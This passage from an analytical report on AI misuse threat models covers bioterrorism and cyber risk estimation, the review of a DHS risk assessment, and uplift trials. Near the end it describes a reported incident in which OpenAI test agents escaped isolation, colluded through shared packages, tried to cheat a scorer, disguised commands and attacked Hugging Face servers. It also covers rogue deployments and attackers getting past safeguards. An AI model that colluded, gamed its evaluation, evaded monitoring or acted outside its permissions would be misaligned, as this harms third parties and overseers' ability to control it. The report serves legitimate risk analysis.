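SaferAI assumes that attackers can get past an AI model's safeguards and that defenders do not improve, which raises its estimates. The missing leak term and the difficulty of capturing rare but enormous losses lower them, so it is unclear whether the totals are too high or too low. SaferAI advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers and considers its risk models more useful for comparisons, such as which attacks defenders should prioritise.

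### Asking experts for the total

A critic of the method objected that two benchmarks contain too little information about a model's likely effect on cybercrime. SaferAI could instead tell experts everything known about the AI model and ask them how much damage it will cause each year. They might then consider effects that the formula leaves out, such as profitable attacks attracting more attackers and victims improving their defences after large losses. Reviewers made a similar complaint about the US government's bioterrorism risk assessment.

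The critic also doubted that easy agreement on narrow questions was a good sign. If experts agree about each step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how to combine the steps, and the organisers have already decided that for them.

SaferAI's researchers replied that experts found narrow questions easier to reason about. When asked a broad question, each expert may imagine a different attack, so the organisers can't tell whether the experts disagree about the risk or about the scenario. Breaking the risk into parts also shows defenders where it comes from. The researchers cited older studies in which breaking risks down improved estimates, but they weren't sure the improvement would remain after they multiplied the parts together. They agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation.

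Murray and colleagues acknowledge part of the objection. An expert estimating whether a state could break into a network can draw on experience of how such attempts usually end, whereas a list of specific methods will inevitably miss some. Nobody has compared the two approaches on AI-enabled cyberattacks whose outcomes are known. For now, organisers can ask for both estimates of the parts and an overall estimate. If the two approaches give very different results, the breakdown may have left out something important.

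### From a laboratory trial to expected deaths

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, uses both approaches. It considers one threat, in which a person or very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. Righetti asks what it would mean if a trial found that, with AI, the share of science and engineering graduates able to make such a virus in a laboratory rose by 10 percentage points. He also supposes that AI could help them produce attack plans that a panel of specialists judged satisfactory.

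His model multiplies six factors: the number of people with the relevant education and money, the share who could succeed in a laboratory, the share whom nobody would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release causes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. He estimates them from case studies, surveys, interviews and data on natural epidemics, then combines them by simulation. The brackets show 90% ranges:

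| | Without this AI | With this AI and no safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make a virus | 89,000 [23,000–405,000] | 981,000 [206,000–4.87 million] |
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.15% [0.02–1.4%] | 1.0% [0.15–13%] |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 [146–35,000] | 14,000 [1,200–305,000] |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk rises only sevenfold, because most of those newly capable lack a PhD in laboratory biology and Righetti considers them less likely to try.

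The hypothetical trial would support only one of the changes behind these figures, the rise in graduates' laboratory success from 1% to 11%. Righetti also assumes that success doubles among people with doctorates and rises tenfold among people without science degrees, and that people without doctorates become twice as likely to try. If he raises only the graduates' success rate to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. A regulator who quotes the 14,000 figure should therefore explain that some of the increase comes from assumptions the trial would not test.

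The central figures are also medians, which understate the mean when a few possible values are very high. If the uncertainty about deaths without AI is roughly lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), a median of 2,000 and Righetti's range imply a mean of about 8,000. Weighing expected deaths against the cost of safeguards requires the mean.

Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the estimates. They gave their own figures for each factor, saw the model's overall estimate, and could then give a different one. Their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. Most final answers were fairly close to the model's, which is modest support for breaking the risk into parts. But the reviewers had read Righetti's draft first, so his figures may have influenced theirs. The reviewers'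 ranges sometimes did not overlap.

Righetti compares the result with OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He values a life at about $8.75 million, so 12,000 extra deaths come to around $100 billion, which he treats as meeting the definition. With the reviewers' medians, the increase is about 6,000 deaths, or $52 billion, which is still thousands of deaths but well short of hundreds of billions of dollars. The verdict depends on which part of the definition the regulator applies, and on whether a yearly average is the right figure to compare with it.

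### Checking whether the verdict flips

A sensitivity check varies one disputed input at a time, over the range informed people consider plausible, to see whether the verdict changes. The table shows this check for the two invented threat models. The tolerance is still 0.001 added successes a year, so the starting verdict is "inadequate" under A and "adequate" under B.

| Input | Range tried | Added risk under A | Added risk under B |
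|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 0.01 to 0.2 | 0.0032 to 0.064: still inadequate | 0.0001 to 0.002: flips above 0.1 attempts |
| Chance of getting the knowledge right with AI | A: 0.3 to 0.7. B: 0.85 to 1 | 0.008 to 0.024: still inadequate | 0.00025 to 0.001: still adequate, just |
| Chance of getting the practical work right with AI | A: 0.8 to 0.9. B: 0.1 to 0.15 | 0.016 to 0.0185: still inadequate | 0.0005 to 0.00275: flips above 0.111 |
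| Chance that the threat model is wrong, if added risk would then be 0.01 | 1% to 10% | 0.0159 to 0.0154: still inadequate | 0.0006 to 0.0015: flips above about 5% |

The "inadequate" verdict under A holds under every change except a switch to B. The "adequate" verdict under B is much more fragile. It changes to "inadequate" if the AI model raises the chance of getting the practical work right from 10% to just over 11%. The evaluators tested only knowledge, so they did not measure this effect.

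Changing one input at a time can miss combinations that change the verdict. Under B, the verdict holds if only attempts rise, to 0.08 a year, or if the AI model only raises the chance of getting the knowledge right, to 0.95. If both happen, the added risk is 0.0012 and the verdict changes. Righetti found a larger effect of this kind. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when he raised only the graduates' laboratory success to 10%, and below 33,000 when he raised only their willingness to attack to one in a million. They exceeded 100,000 when he raised both. Evaluators should therefore also test joint changes to inputs that are likely to change together, as these two are if people are more willing to try something that AI has made easier.

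The developer in the invented example should publish the conditions with its verdict. It could say that the AI model is adequate if practical skill is the bottleneck, attackers make fewer than 0.1 attempts a year, and the AI model gives almost no help with practical work. A regulator who calls the AI model inadequate needs to state only one main condition, that knowledge is the bottleneck, but has to defend it against specialists who disagree.

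## Having the threat model reviewed from outside

Specialists who disagree about a bottleneck can all have calculated correctly, so an outsider judging which threat model deserves more trust has to examine the models themselves, including the parts that can't be checked by testing the AI system.

### Validation without a record of attacks

*Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (National Research Council, 2010) distinguishes verification from validation. Verification checks that a risk model does the calculations its builders intended. Validation checks that its results match what happens in the world, often by comparing past predictions with outcomes.

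Flood modellers can do a good deal of validation using decades of river records and geological traces of older floods. But they have little data on deaths, since only about 20 river floods in the United States since 1900 have killed ten or more people. The Council noted that well-established risk assessments are often uncertain by a factor of three to ten, or more. A wide range alone is therefore no reason to reject an estimate of AI risk, provided the developer can explain where the uncertainty comes from.

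For a biological attack planned with an AI system, there are hardly any outcomes to compare. A reviewer cannot show that the threat model is right, but can look for ways in which it is wrong:

- Structure: does it contain the main routes to harm, and does it combine the steps correctly?
- Inputs: does each number have a source, and do the records show where experts disagreed?
- Detail: does the model have more steps than anyone has data for?
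- Response: do the attackers in the model change their plans when defences change?
- Reproduction: can another team get the same result from the documents?
- Fitness: does the model answer the question that the decision depends on?

If a threat model passes all six checks, a search for faults has found none. This is weaker validation than a flood model can get, so a reviewer should state which faults the search covered.

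### A ranking of 28 biological agents

The US Department of Homeland Security had its threat model for bioterrorism reviewed from outside. A 2004 presidential directive called for regular assessments of biological threats to guide biodefence spending. The Department completed its first in 2006, using a contractor, the Battelle Memorial Institute. It then asked the National Research Council for an independent review, published as *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). The Department wrote a long rebuttal, so outsiders can compare the two sides' arguments, although the assessment itself is secret.

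The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the review, explains how the assessment worked for the 28 agents it covered, including anthrax. For each agent, analysts drew an event tree, a branching diagram of what could happen next at each of 17 stages, including choosing a target, obtaining the agent, producing it and avoiding arrest. Experts estimated the probability of each branch. A computer multiplied the probabilities along each path together, then by the expected deaths, and added up the results for all the paths.

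Each agent needed at least 5,448 separate probabilities, and the largest tree the Department reported had 192,928 scenarios. A typical scenario might have a probability of one in ten billion and kill tens of thousands of people.

Five members of the review committee argued in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) that multiplying so many small probabilities would have made the risk of the September 11 attacks look insignificant. This is one of their weaker arguments. Any attack looks improbable if analysts describe it in enough detail, but the assessment added the scenarios together, so the total would be too low only if the probabilities were too low or the tree left out important routes.

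### One agreed error and several disputed ones

The clearest mathematical error concerned repeat attacks. Suppose one attack has succeeded, and each further attack succeeds with probability λ until the authorities stop the attackers. The expected number of successful attacks is:

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1 / (1 − λ)

If λ is 0.9, the correct answer is 10. The Department's report used 1 + λ/(1 + λ)², which gives about 1.25. Battelle later offered 1 + λ/(1 − λ)², which gives 91. The committee had caught the first error by setting λ to 1, an extreme value at which the attacks never stop but the Department's formula still gives only 1.25. A reviewer can do this check without any data on terrorists.

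The Department of Homeland Security's *DHS S&T Technical Review of NRC Draft Report* (2008) accepted that the formula was wrong but called this the only real mathematical error the committee had found. It put the effect on absolute risk at a factor of two, whereas the committee had said an order of magnitude. The size of the error depends on λ, and the committee had chosen 0.9 only as an illustration. At 0.9 the original formula gives a result too low by a factor of eight, and at 0.6 by a factor of about two.

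The Department of Homeland Security also said the error did not affect the published results, because the assessment reported each agent's share of the total risk. That is true if the error changed every agent's risk in the same proportion. But in the event tree, how often terrorist groups started attacks affected both the chance of repeat attacks and the choice of target, so some agents' shares could have changed more than others. Outsiders cannot check this without the secret figures.

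The committee's summary refers to mathematical and statistical mistakes that "corrupted results". The Department replied that the other alleged errors were misunderstandings of how its software drew random samples, so the public record shows only one agreed error and several disputed ones. The committee had a better reason to remove repeat attacks from the model. After a first attack, both the terrorists and the government would change their behaviour, so even a correct formula would use outdated probabilities.

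### Too much detail for the data

The committee also criticised a model of how disease spreads from person to person. It said the model needed information about infection and recovery that did not exist for any of the 28 agents, so the results looked more precise than they were.

The Department replied that the committee had reviewed the wrong model. In 2006 the Department had used this type of model for only the six contagious agents, with figures drawn from more than 2,800 articles. The presentation the committee criticised described plans for the 2008 assessment. If this account is right, it answers most of the criticism of the 2006 results. It does not show whether the plans were sound, since the Department proposed to use the same type of model for all the agents.

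A second dispute about detail concerned how to record uncertainty. The Department asked experts for a range of values for each probability. The committee showed that using a single number for each probability would give the same average risk. For example, if a step is equally likely to have a 10% or a 30% chance of success, the average risk is the same as if the chance were 20%. The Department answered that the ranges showed leaders how uncertain the ranking was. Without them, leaders might have taken the order of the agents as settled.

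Both sides had a point, because they were talking about different results. Single numbers are enough to calculate an average, but showing which places in a ranking could change requires ranges. The committee's shortcut also works only if the uncertainties about different steps are independent. Suppose an attack has two steps, and the attackers are equally likely to be a weak group with a 10% chance of succeeding at each step or a strong group with a 50% chance. Multiplying the averages gives 30% × 30% = 9%, but the true average is 13%. The Department's software sampled the steps independently, so this problem did not affect its comparison. It could easily affect a model of AI misuse, since an attacker who is good at one step is often good at the next.

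### Shares of an unknown total

The assessment published each agent's risk only as a share of the total, without the total itself. The committee objected that nobody could reproduce the results or use them to choose defences. It gave the example of a cheap detector that, with better emergency procedures, would cut expected deaths from every agent by two-thirds. The published shares would stay the same, so the assessment would show no benefit.

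The Department replied that it had explained the calculation to the committee, that White House officials had asked for relative risks, and that it could remove the scaling at the "push of a button". This answers the complaint that the scaling was unexplained, but it doesn't address the example of the detector. If restoring the absolute figures was easy, the Department could have supplied both absolute and relative figures.

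A developer faces the same problem if it ranks its threats and then protects against the top three. The ranking may be a good guide to which threat to study first, but someone has to estimate how much risk remains to judge whether it is acceptable.

### Attackers who respond to defences

The committee's most important criticism was that the model treated terrorists' choices like earthquakes or equipment failures. Experts estimated the probability that terrorists would choose each target and agent, and the model kept those probabilities fixed. Even if scientists discovered that an agent was far deadlier than they had thought, the model would not assign a higher probability to terrorists choosing it. The committee wanted attackers' choices to be results of the analysis instead of inputs.

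An invented example shows how much this can matter for AI. Attackers make 100 attempts a year to get dangerous help from a model. They try to get past its safeguards in 70 attempts and use stolen accounts that are exempt from the safeguards in the other 30. Each method works 10% of the time, so ten attempts succeed. The developer then improves the safeguards so that attempts to get past them work only 1% of the time.

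| How attackers respond | Successful attempts per year |
|---|---|
| Nobody changes method | 0.7 + 3 = 3.7 |
| Half of those facing the safeguards switch to stolen accounts | 0.35 + 6.5 = 6.85 |
| Everyone switches to stolen accounts | 10 |

A developer who uses fixed probabilities would report that the improvement prevented 63% of successful attempts. If everyone switches, it prevented none.

*Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a later chapter of the National Research Council's review, offers three alternatives. The simplest is a decision tree in which analysts keep random branches for events that attackers cannot control, but assume that an attacker with a choice takes the option with the greatest expected damage.

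Another alternative has three stages: the government chooses its defences, attackers see them and choose the most damaging attack, and the government then limits the damage with whatever it has already bought. For instance, officials can distribute an anthrax vaccine after an attack only if they have stocked one. This method is meant to help choose a set of defences within a budget.

The third alternative uses game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what an opponent does, and allows the damage from each attack to vary at random. At the time, it could not select a whole set of defences, and nobody knew how long it would take to run on a problem of realistic size. The committee said a single method might not be enough.

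It also recommended red teaming as a check on the scenarios the model favoured. People who have studied an adversary's culture and tactics play the attackers and try to win. They may find a route the analysts overlooked, but the exercise cannot show how to divide a budget among defences.

The Department had two main replies. First, the experts had considered terrorists' aims when they estimated the probabilities. The committee had written in its draft that the assessment "does not consider intelligent adversaries", but in the published version it says only that the assessment does not model them properly. Second, the alternatives assume that terrorists know which attack would do the most harm, which the US government cannot always predict with its own models. Analysts would need data on what terrorists believe an attack would achieve, and the Department said that no such data existed.

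The second reply is a good objection to treating the worst attack as a forecast, and the committee called its own approach conservative. But the Department of Homeland Security did not show that fixed probabilities remain valid after defences change. Its *Attachments to the DHS S&T Technical Review of NRC Draft Report* (2008) include a paper in which the risk analysts Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt defend event trees but say that analysts must reassess the probabilities when they consider new defences.

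Ezell and von Winterfeldt also polled seven specialists. Five agreed that event trees and similar methods are useful for analysing terrorism, and the two with reservations wanted to add other methods rather than abandon these. The poll is good evidence against rejecting event trees in general, but not evidence that the Department used them well, because the specialists may not have known the 2006 assessment.

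Reviewers can assess an AI threat model without settling how well informed attackers are. They can ask for the result if no attackers switch routes and if all of them do, which in the example gives 3.7 and 10. If both results are tolerable, the decision does not depend on how well informed attackers are. If only 3.7 is tolerable, the developer needs evidence that attackers would not find or use the other route.

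Multiplying attempts by success rate by harm has the same weakness. In 2010 the National Research Council rejected a similar formula for calculating terrorism risk, the product of threat, vulnerability and consequences, because a change in one factor can change the others. Better safeguards may also discourage attackers altogether, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the risk.

### From "adequate but incomplete" to "should not be used"

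The committee's interim report, the National Research Council's *Methodological Improvements to the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Agent Risk Analysis* (2007), called the method "adequate but incomplete", according to the Department. A year later, the National Research Council advised against basing any decision on the assessment until the Department had corrected it under an independent panel's supervision.

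The committee said it had changed its mind after receiving the full assessment and holding further meetings. The Department replied it had sent copies to the chair and another member in October 2006, before the interim report came out. Whichever account is fairer, a committee should not call a method adequate before its members have read the full documentation.

The final verdict was also too broad. The Department's customers wanted to know which agents mattered most, and a second, simpler analysis in the same assessment confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. Because the Department did both analyses itself, the agreement gives modest support for using the ranking to decide which agents to study first. The assessment was much less suitable for choosing defences, because its attackers did not respond to them and the published figures did not show total risk. The committee could have approved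 the assessment for the first use and rejected it for the second.

The committee made 13 recommendations, and those on transparency and speed apply most directly to AI. It wanted the Department to define its technical terms, publish the mathematics and the source of every input, and build a tool that could quickly test a new assumption. It also wanted a short method for assessing newly recognised threats before starting a full study. AI developers need a similar method, since a new model may arrive before a long review is finished.

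The Department of Homeland Security's *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations. The Department had already added indirect economic losses and effects on agriculture to its 2008 assessment. Parnell and colleagues wrote that none of the changes in that assessment altered the committee's findings. Two years later, the National Research Council was still unsure that the Department's leaders fully understood the model.

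### Approval for one use at a time

The US Department of Defense approves models and simulations for specific uses under its Instruction 5000.61. Verification establishes that the builders implemented the model as designed, and validation establishes how accurately it represents the real world for its intended use. An official then accredits the model, meaning they formally accept it for a specific purpose. Testers have to ask similar questions about the simulated weapons and forces that represent an enemy in an operational test.

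AI evaluators could adopt much of this. A group of students who play novice attackers is also a threat representation, so someone should compare their skills, money and time with what is known about real attackers. A named official could then accept the exercise as evidence for one decision, such as releasing a model through the developer's own servers. Publishing the same model for download would need a new acceptance. The comparison with real attackers is the hardest part to carry over, because military testers can often check a simulated missile against intelligence or measurements of the real weapon, while AI evaluators may have no examples of the attacker they have imagined.

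Engineers also often combine probability estimates with a fixed requirement, such as that a flood barrier must withstand a storm of a chosen severity, known as the design storm. New Orleans had such a barrier when Hurricane Katrina arrived in 2005. In some places the water rose above the barrier's design height, and in others the barrier collapsed at lower water levels because the soil under it was weaker than engineers had assumed. A fixed requirement therefore needs its own review, both of the event it covers and of whether the protection would work in that event.

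The developer of an AI model could require that every request pass through the safeguards, and separately estimate how often attackers would get past them. The requirement does not depend on who the attackers are. The Federal Emergency Management Agency similarly reduced the weight of threat in some of its grant formulas from 0.20 to 0.10, so that its priorities would depend less on assumptions about attackers. Relying less on these assumptions is sensible when the threat model is unsettled, as long as the protection works against many kinds of attack.

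### Choosing reviewers and giving them access

Both sides of the 2008 dispute had interests that readers needed to know about. The committee's chair had developed the decision-tree alternative. The committee's draft said this alternative "resolves all of the major deficiencies" in the assessment, while the published version says only that it has the potential to do so. On the other side, the Department had commissioned the paper defending event trees, and von Winterfeldt directed a research centre whose economic models the Department planned to use. These interests do not make either side wrong, but reviewers should disclose them and let someone else assess their methods.

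Secrecy also weakened the review. The Department pointed out that the people who checked the committee's report could not read the classified assessment, so they had to rely on the committee's description of it. Developers who withhold details of biological threats will create the same problem. At least two reviewers should see the withheld material and write separate opinions, and the developer should be able to publish a reply to each.

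Some AI developers have already accepted outside review. METR, for example, has reviewed risk reporting by Google DeepMind and Anthropic. For many other developers, outsiders have little to examine, since some published policies do not describe the attacker. A rating of published policies can expose such gaps, but because it measures disclosure, a company could earn a high score for a detailed threat model that is wrong.

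Reviewers can use a checklist of defeaters to examine the substance of the threat model as well as what the developer disclosed. Besides the defeaters that Goemans and colleagues list for a safety case, the 2006 assessment suggests several for the threat model, such as assuming that attackers never respond or using numbers with no known source. Each defeater needs a stated consequence, because otherwise the developer can acknowledge it and leave the claim unchanged.

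### A review protocol

Reviewers can make the following checks before any attack has happened. They should first check whether the threat model can inform the named decision, because if it can't, it doesn't need a long technical review.

| Check | What the reviewer does | Finding that should suspend the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Compares the model's results with the decision they support | The developer uses a ranking to show that total risk is acceptable |
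| Structure | Tries extreme values, and asks people who have not seen the scenarios to propose routes | A formula gives an impossible answer, or someone finds an easier route that the model leaves out |
| Inputs | Traces every number that could reverse the verdict to its source, including experts who dissented | A decisive number has no source, or hides a serious disagreement |
| Detail | Merges steps and recalculates | The verdict depends on extra steps for which nobody has data |
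| Response | Moves attackers to the easiest route left after each new safeguard | The verdict holds only if attackers ignore the safeguard |
| Reproduction | Gives the documents to a second team and asks it to rebuild the result | The second team cannot do so, or reaches the opposite verdict |

If the second team reaches a different answer, reviewers should find out which assumption caused the difference before they average the two answers. After the September 11 attacks, leading researchers disagreed about which responses would contain a smallpox epidemic, even though they had good data from past outbreaks. It took them several years to discover that the disagreement came mainly from different assumptions about when patients become infectious and how quickly health services would act.

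The same checks apply to a regulator who finds safeguards inadequate. If that finding assumes that every attacker knows the best route, the regulator should say so.

Other checks need data from trials, monitoring or incidents:

| Question | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Did the model predict the right number of attempts? | Counts of attempts, with an estimate of how many went undetected |
| Did it identify the hardest step? | Records of where attackers or trial participants failed |
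| Do attackers switch routes as predicted? | Observations before and after a change in safeguards |
| Are the experts' probabilities reliable? | Dated forecasts compared with what happened |

The developer should write down its predictions before collecting these data, so that it cannot later adjust the threat model to fit them. The National Research Council recommended keeping similar records for terrorism experts, covering their assumptions about attackers' intentions and abilities, dissenting views, and how often each assumption proved correct.

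## Testing the threat model by experiment and against incidents

A threat model that includes a bottleneck predicts where attackers will fail. Researchers can test that prediction without staging an attack by comparing how well novices do one part of the work with and without an AI model. Two such trials have examined the disputed case of a novice who wants to make a biological weapon, and their results seem to conflict.

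### Plans on paper and work at the bench

In Anthropic's two-day planning trial, every plan contained critical failures, but people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% and the control group scored 25%, a ratio of 2.53. This was below the threshold of 2.8 that Anthropic had set, though the company applied stricter protections as a precaution. The margin was narrow, because the same 63% would have met the threshold if the control group had scored 22.5%.

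In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a core sequence of laboratory tasks, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some without. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the sequence, compared with five of the 76 in the control group (6.6%). In an analysis they added after the trial, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a single task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

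One reason for the difference is the scoring. A plan with ten essential parts can score higher by going from two or three correct parts to six and still be useless, whereas a laboratory sequence counts as complete only if every task works. Another reason is that a model can write much of a plan itself, but at the bench the novice has to do the work, notice that something has gone wrong, and describe the problem well enough to get useful advice.

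Both results fit a threat model in which novices lack knowledge but lack practical skill even more. In both of the invented threat models described earlier, 8% of attempts succeed without AI. With AI, 40% succeed if knowledge is the bottleneck and 9% if practical skill is. Among 77 people, that would be about 31 successes in the first case and about seven in the second. The laboratory trial's four successes are much closer to seven, which is good evidence against the more alarming threat model for novices using the AI models of mid-2025.

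The result is weaker evidence against a modest effect. The success rate in the AI group was about 0.8 times the rate in the control group, and a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 2.8. This excludes a fivefold increase but not a doubling. With groups of this size, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the AI group's true completion rate was about 22%, more than three times the control group's rate.

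The estimate for single tasks leaves even more uncertainty about a whole attack. If an attack required three independent tasks like these, a factor of 1.4 at each would multiply the chance of completing all three by 2.7. The low end of the range would multiply that chance by 0.4 and the high end by 18, provided no task's success rate reached 100% first.

Neither trial shows how much AI would help a trained group that is stuck on one step. They also don't test whether anyone would want to attack, could get the materials, or would escape notice. Nobody could safely test the plans from Anthropic's trial in a laboratory to see which of the failures would have stopped the work.

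The models tested are also out of date. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices with a 2026 model. A developer that cites the trial by Hong and colleagues in support of a current model assumes that later progress has not changed the result, and should record that assumption.

### Designing a trial that could change the verdict

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) review earlier studies of harmful uplift, including several by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They find samples that are too small, missing control groups, and methods too different to compare. They recommend that studies include at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools, the AI model alone, and people working with the model.

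Testing Opus 4 without a human partner would help explain the planning trial's result. If it also scores 63% alone, the participants were mostly passing on its work, and their own skill hardly matters at this step. If it scores only 40%, the participants added something, and more skilled people might get better plans from the same model.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking a proxy task by describing tasks along several dimensions and calculating how similar they are. Researchers would first show that the proxy predicts performance on similar tasks, and only then draw conclusions about a less similar target. The paper gives an R² above 0.25 on new data as an example of strong enough prediction, meaning that the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in performance.

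That is a low bar for a claim about mass casualties, since it could leave almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained. The check also leaves out the dangerous task, so the last step is still an extrapolation. But it could settle the narrower question of whether planning scores are a good proxy for practical success. Researchers could ask the same novices to plan a harmless laboratory procedure and then carry it out. If good planners did no better at carrying it out than poor ones, planning scores would be a bad proxy.

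The paper's main measure is the score with AI divided by the score without it. Ratios make different studies easier to compare, but they don't show the starting score. A rise from 1% to 5% is fivefold and a rise from 40% to 80% is only twofold, yet the second adds ten times as many successes. Because scores can't exceed 100%, the ratio also can't exceed four if the control group scores 25%. A trial like Anthropic's could therefore never show the fivefold uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example of a worrying effect.

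They also propose to treat the ratio as infinite when people without AI have no ability, and to give such a model the highest level of scrutiny. In a small trial, an infinite ratio could easily occur by chance. Suppose 5% of people succeed with or without AI and each group has 20 members. There is a 23% chance that nobody in the control group succeeds and somebody in the AI group does, which would make a useless model appear to create a new ability. Researchers should therefore report the number of successes and a confidence interval alongside any infinite ratio.

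For trials that find no effect, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test. Researchers decide beforehand how large an effect would matter, then check whether the data rule out one that large. By the same approximation as before, the laboratory trial would rule out a fivefold increase but not a doubling. A regulator could not conclude that AI helps novices at the bench either, because the range for single tasks includes no effect and even a harmful one.

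Human trials take months, so the paper suggests using benchmark scores to forecast the uplift from new models and saving trials for spot checks. Developers would first need comparable trials on older models to estimate how benchmark scores relate to uplift. The two biological trials also show that developers would need separate forecasts for planning and practical work.

### Spies and criminals who used Claude

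Incidents can test parts of a threat model that trials leave out, such as who attacks and what they want. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those behind the operations included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals.

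In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign, labelled GTG-1002, in which a suspected state-sponsored group used AI to carry out attacks with considerable autonomy. By September 2026, Anthropic had found attackers in every class it investigated working the same way, partly because anyone can download software that reproduces much of the method.

One of the new cases involves a group whose methods and targets are consistent with Russian state espionage. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe, and used AI at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting stolen data. It also had AI rewrite its malware whenever security software detected it. A threat model with fixed probabilities leaves out this kind of automated response to new defences, because it rests on the assumption that a new defence keeps working.

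The criminal cases include suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. One of them broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another case, an attacker spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with an AI account key stolen from a victim. Vetting new customers would not have stopped this attacker, because the account belonged to a legitimate customer.

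Some of this was easy to foresee, since state hackers and extortion gangs were attacking companies long before language models existed. SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios included state espionage and ransomware. But SaferAI's simulated experts predicted that AI tools would hinder state spies, and the estimated risk from them fell. The Russian case is evidence against that reasoning, though one case is not enough to tell whether the total risk from state espionage has risen.

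The case also shows that skilled attackers can benefit without learning anything new. Anthropic looks for uplift in speed, scale and depth. Evaluators who test only whether a model can do things state hackers cannot would miss an increase in the number of targets those hackers can handle. In the risk formula, AI may raise the number of attempts even if the chance of success stays the same.

Anthropic's cases also include the surveillance of dissidents and the development of conventional weapons, neither of which is among the four risks that the European Code always requires companies to assess. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios, which often makes it hard to check what a company expected.

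Anthropic also argues that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, and that investigators can no longer tell who is behind an attack from its sophistication. The first claim is plausible, but there is no control group to test it against, and ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts. The second is a useful warning for anyone who builds attacker profiles from incident records, because an investigator who assumes that sophisticated attacks come from experts may wrongly record a novice with good tools as a state agency.

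### Seven hundred agents attack Hugging Face

The largest agent incident of 2026 had no human attacker. In July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate through a shared store of software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI found that the agents ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

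Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another. The agents soon found out how to get the correct answers by cheating, but they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

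The two investigations differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI names attempts to look up solutions online as a main cause of the incident, while METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers would remove a reason to steal them but would not stop agents from trying to fool the scorer.

OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their own goals. Its own evidence suggests the combination was less rare. More than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved. Agents had been leaving one another notes during other training work since May, and had already reached the internet without permission. Any developer that runs many persistent agents on hard tasks and shared infrastructure should expect something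 similar.

Much of this route had already been described in print. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an assessment of agents used inside four AI companies, examined "rogue deployments", in which agents run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It judged that internal agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not make them highly robust, and it expected their robustness to increase substantially within months. In the same period, Anthropic listed a persistent rogue deployment inside the company among its eight pathways to catastrophe.

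| Feature of the July attack | What people had published beforehand |
|---|---|
| Agents act without permission inside a developer | METR and Anthropic had both described this |
| Isolated agents cooperate | Anthropic had listed limited opportunity for collusion as a reason to trust its own alignment tests |
| Agents attack another company | Anthropic's definition of sabotage covered the organisation in which a model works. One pathway concerned other AI developers |
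| Agents falsify the record of their actions | METR's catalogue contained attempts at deception, but no effective erasure of evidence |
| The aim is a better test score | Researchers had known of this behaviour for a decade, mostly as simple shortcuts |

The existing threat models therefore covered the general danger but were less useful for predicting how it would unfold. The behaviour of OpenAI's agents gives Anthropic a reason to retest its argument about collusion, though it does not refute that argument, which concerned Anthropic's own models.

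The record of past incidents was the least reliable guide. In METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 25 cases combined overreach with deception, but routine monitoring could have caught all of them. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents in the July attack had disguised some of their commands, though only on a small scale. OpenAI wrote that no tampering it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two organisations may be referring to different records, and a reviewer deciding how far to trust the monitoring should ask which records each one means.

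OpenAI's main conclusion is that organisations should stop assuming that sophisticated cyber operations need continuous human direction. Threat models in which an attack is limited by the number of people available, or by how long they can concentrate, need to be revised for agents. The incident does not show that criminals can already direct a collective of agents, though OpenAI considers this a credible near-term threat.

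### Anthropic's breaches and the August rating

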